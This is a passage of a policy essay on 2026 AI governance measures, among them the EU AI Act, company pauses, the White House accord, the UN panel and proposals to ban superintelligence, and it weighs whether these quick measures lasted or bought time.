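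The European Union's AI Act is the only measure here with substantial penalties. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, more than five years later, in August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Few people outside the industry had used such models when the Commission drafted the law, so legislators added most of these rules during the legislative process. In July 2026 the EU postponed the law's requirements for high-risk uses, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

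| Measure | Starting point | Took effect | Legally binding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Company decision | September 2023 | No | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's training pause | Attack in July 2026 | By August 2026 | No | It lasted two weeks, and a broader pause followed in September |
| White House accord | Attack in July 2026 | Signed September 2026 | No | Companies agreed deadlines for December and January |
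| US–China incident channel | Agreement in September 2026 | No date given | No | Details were still open in November |
| UN panel and dialogue | Compact of September 2024 | First dialogue in July 2026 | No | The panel issued a warning in September |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal in April 2021 | Enforcement from August 2026 | Yes | The EU postponed other parts of the law |

As with the nuclear agreements, the lightest duties came first. A large market that already has a legislature and regulators can pass binding law without waiting for a treaty, as the EU did with the AI Act. The Act applies to American companies that sell in Europe, but not to a system that a company trains elsewhere and uses only internally.

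### Pacing, prohibition and other positions

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported him. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has worked on AI risk since 2014, welcomed such calls but considered them inadequate. In *Statement*, a response to that month's speeches at the UN, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), wants every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, and halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself. Countries would bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets.

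These are stopgaps, although drafting a licensing system would take more than a few weeks. Exclusion from markets could work the way the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did. Liability is less suitable for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, but it might still discourage the carelessness that causes smaller accidents first.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that pacing would achieve nothing because a slower route to superintelligence leads to the same danger. He says governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide, beginning with national bans and agreements between pairs of countries. In *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, an article for the Spectator, he complains that governments are busy "putting out the fire of the day". Ord uses the same image to argue for an institution, while Miotti uses it to ask governments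 to address the much larger danger from AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree with Miotti about delay. They told Axios' *First look* (2026) that if superintelligence arrived more slowly, society would have more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. Larsen wants the transition to take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than a single year. A pause helps if people use the time to make the technology safer or to build an institution that can control it, though Miotti is right about a pause that only postpones the danger.

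Miotti's own longer plan needs such an institution. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with three colleagues, proposes to prevent superintelligence for twenty years and to establish a stable system of international oversight. He therefore agrees with the defenders of institutions more than his recent articles suggest, but he thinks a prohibition has to come first because otherwise there may be no time to build anything else.

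The ban has some political support. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and Britain. The British bill would also require the government to seek an international ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament asked the government to back a ban, but ministers said it was not the right approach. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a British peer, argues for a moratorium and notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Players in the experiments by Kosfeld and colleagues often set the same condition.

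Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, cites the ozone layer as proof that the world can cooperate quickly. The Montreal Protocol followed soon after the discovery of the Antarctic hole, but thirteen years after the first warning, and manufacturers could replace CFCs. Supporters of an AI ban propose AI tools built for limited purposes, such as finding medicines, as a substitute. These probably would not satisfy companies and armies that want systems able to do everything.

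In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Both examples are discouraging about how strong and how fast global governance can be, because the nuclear powers kept their arsenals and governments still cannot sign the pandemic agreement.

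The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü once led, is a better precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, about four years after governments began signing it. It gave the organisation's inspectors access to military sites and private factories, and by 2023 the United States, Russia and every other country that had declared stockpiles had destroyed them. But those governments no longer placed much military value on chemical weapons, whereas they expect AI to decide future wars.

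Robinson wants governments to act on AI before a permanent regime is in place. She signed a declaration by The Elders, a group of former leaders, that urges governments to act now and gives the UN an essential role. Austin (2026), in *Mandela's Legacy in Action*, dates it to 27 March. By November she was saying that AI had "gone far enough" and that people should "pause it definitely", according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*. She thought it would be useful if the AI bubble burst, because that would leave time to set up proper governance. Like Ord, she wants both a stopgap and a lasting institution.

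In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) says that with a few years to spare she would hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly. Since there may not be time, she proposes starting with a consultation that AI companies would run through their chatbots, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online and, if time allowed, the assemblies would ratify, change or replace it.

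Landemore's design answers part of the community-first objection to Ord by showing how public participation could begin quickly. The first stage is feasible because AI companies can already reach enough people. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February, and Anthropic once used an AI system to interview nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries within a week. But the companies whose conduct is at issue would control both the consultation and the models that summarise it. Landemore admits this, and cites an investigation that found the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed.

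The constitution would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades, and expects countries that refuse it to lose access to chips and joint safety research. Only the governments and companies that control those things could withhold them, so the plan still depends on persuading a few powerful states. The constitution might give those states better reasons to act, but would not reduce the risk by itself.

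Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, calls runaway AI a science-fiction fantasy and the proposed remedies unrealistic and ineffective. It argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. Systems that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine, so a ban might remove tools people need against pandemics, asteroids or climate change.

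That is a fair warning that a stopgap can raise some risks while lowering others. But it is a weak argument that AI itself is safe, because a technology can reduce several dangers and still create a larger one. It is also a weaker objection to a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave existing research tools in use. The reply supports government standards and independent testing, so its author and Aguirre might agree on some first steps, though for completely different reasons.

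President Trump objects mainly to international control. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements to watch. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that nobody can govern a technology they don't understand. He is using the evidence dilemma as a reason to wait, but governments can act without full understanding, as they did with the Montreal Protocol.

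### Whether quick measures lasted and bought time

Several of the quick measures did not last in their original form. Anthropic's pledge lasted less than two and a half years. The international summits on AI safety, which Britain began in 2023, changed their subject even sooner. Chesterman recalls that the 2025 meeting replaced "safety" with "action", and that many attendees thought it did more to promote AI than to manage it. Around the same time, Britain and the United States renamed the safety institutes they had set up after the first summit. The accord has not yet reached its first deadline, so it's too early to judge how well it will last.

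Speed was only one reason for this fragility. Governments and companies could also leave, delay or rewrite an arrangement when their interests changed, even if it had taken years to make. The EU spent years on its law and still postponed part of it, and the minimum corporate tax took long negotiations before the American withdrawal undid much of it. A slower measure avoids this problem only if its founders use the extra time to deter members from leaving, as the ozone negotiators did.

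It is harder to show that the quick measures gave people time to build lasting ones. OpenAI's August pause gave it two weeks to tighten its controls, but they failed again in September. The failures might have been worse without the pause, but nobody can tell. The accord, the incident channel and the declaration by Finland, Norway and other countries followed within three months of the attack, but the incidents and Coxon's resignation probably contributed more to them than the pauses did.

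The UN panel is better evidence for the defenders of institutions. Governments had created it before the attack, so it could respond that same summer. On 21 September it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", Aguirre notes, and two days later the heads of AI companies briefed the Security Council. Nobody could have founded the panel in ten weeks. But the panel can only report, and neither the warning nor the briefing obliged anyone to act.

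Chesterman thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis, though he acknowledges the ozone agreement as an exception. So far the 2026 crisis has had much the same effect as the Cuban missile crisis, which led to a hotline but left the dangerous programmes running. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he expected deadly AI mistakes to continue until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. He wants governments to work out beforehand how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

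Stopgaps could also make lasting measures less likely. The accord may let politicians say that the companies already have the problem under control, though it may instead become the basis of a law, as the White House has considered. Critics in Congress are pressing for more. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban before 2027, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

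Deadlines this short are hard for any new global institution to meet. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on enforceable limits on AI by the end of 2026, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. That allowed fifteen months, less than the Montreal Protocol needed after talks on limits began. By December 2026 the United States and China were still discussing how to tell each other about accidents. Larsen hopes a slowdown could provide a decade, which would have been enough for every nuclear or ozone agreement that took effect. But gaining that time would require a stopgap that no competing company or government could end alone.
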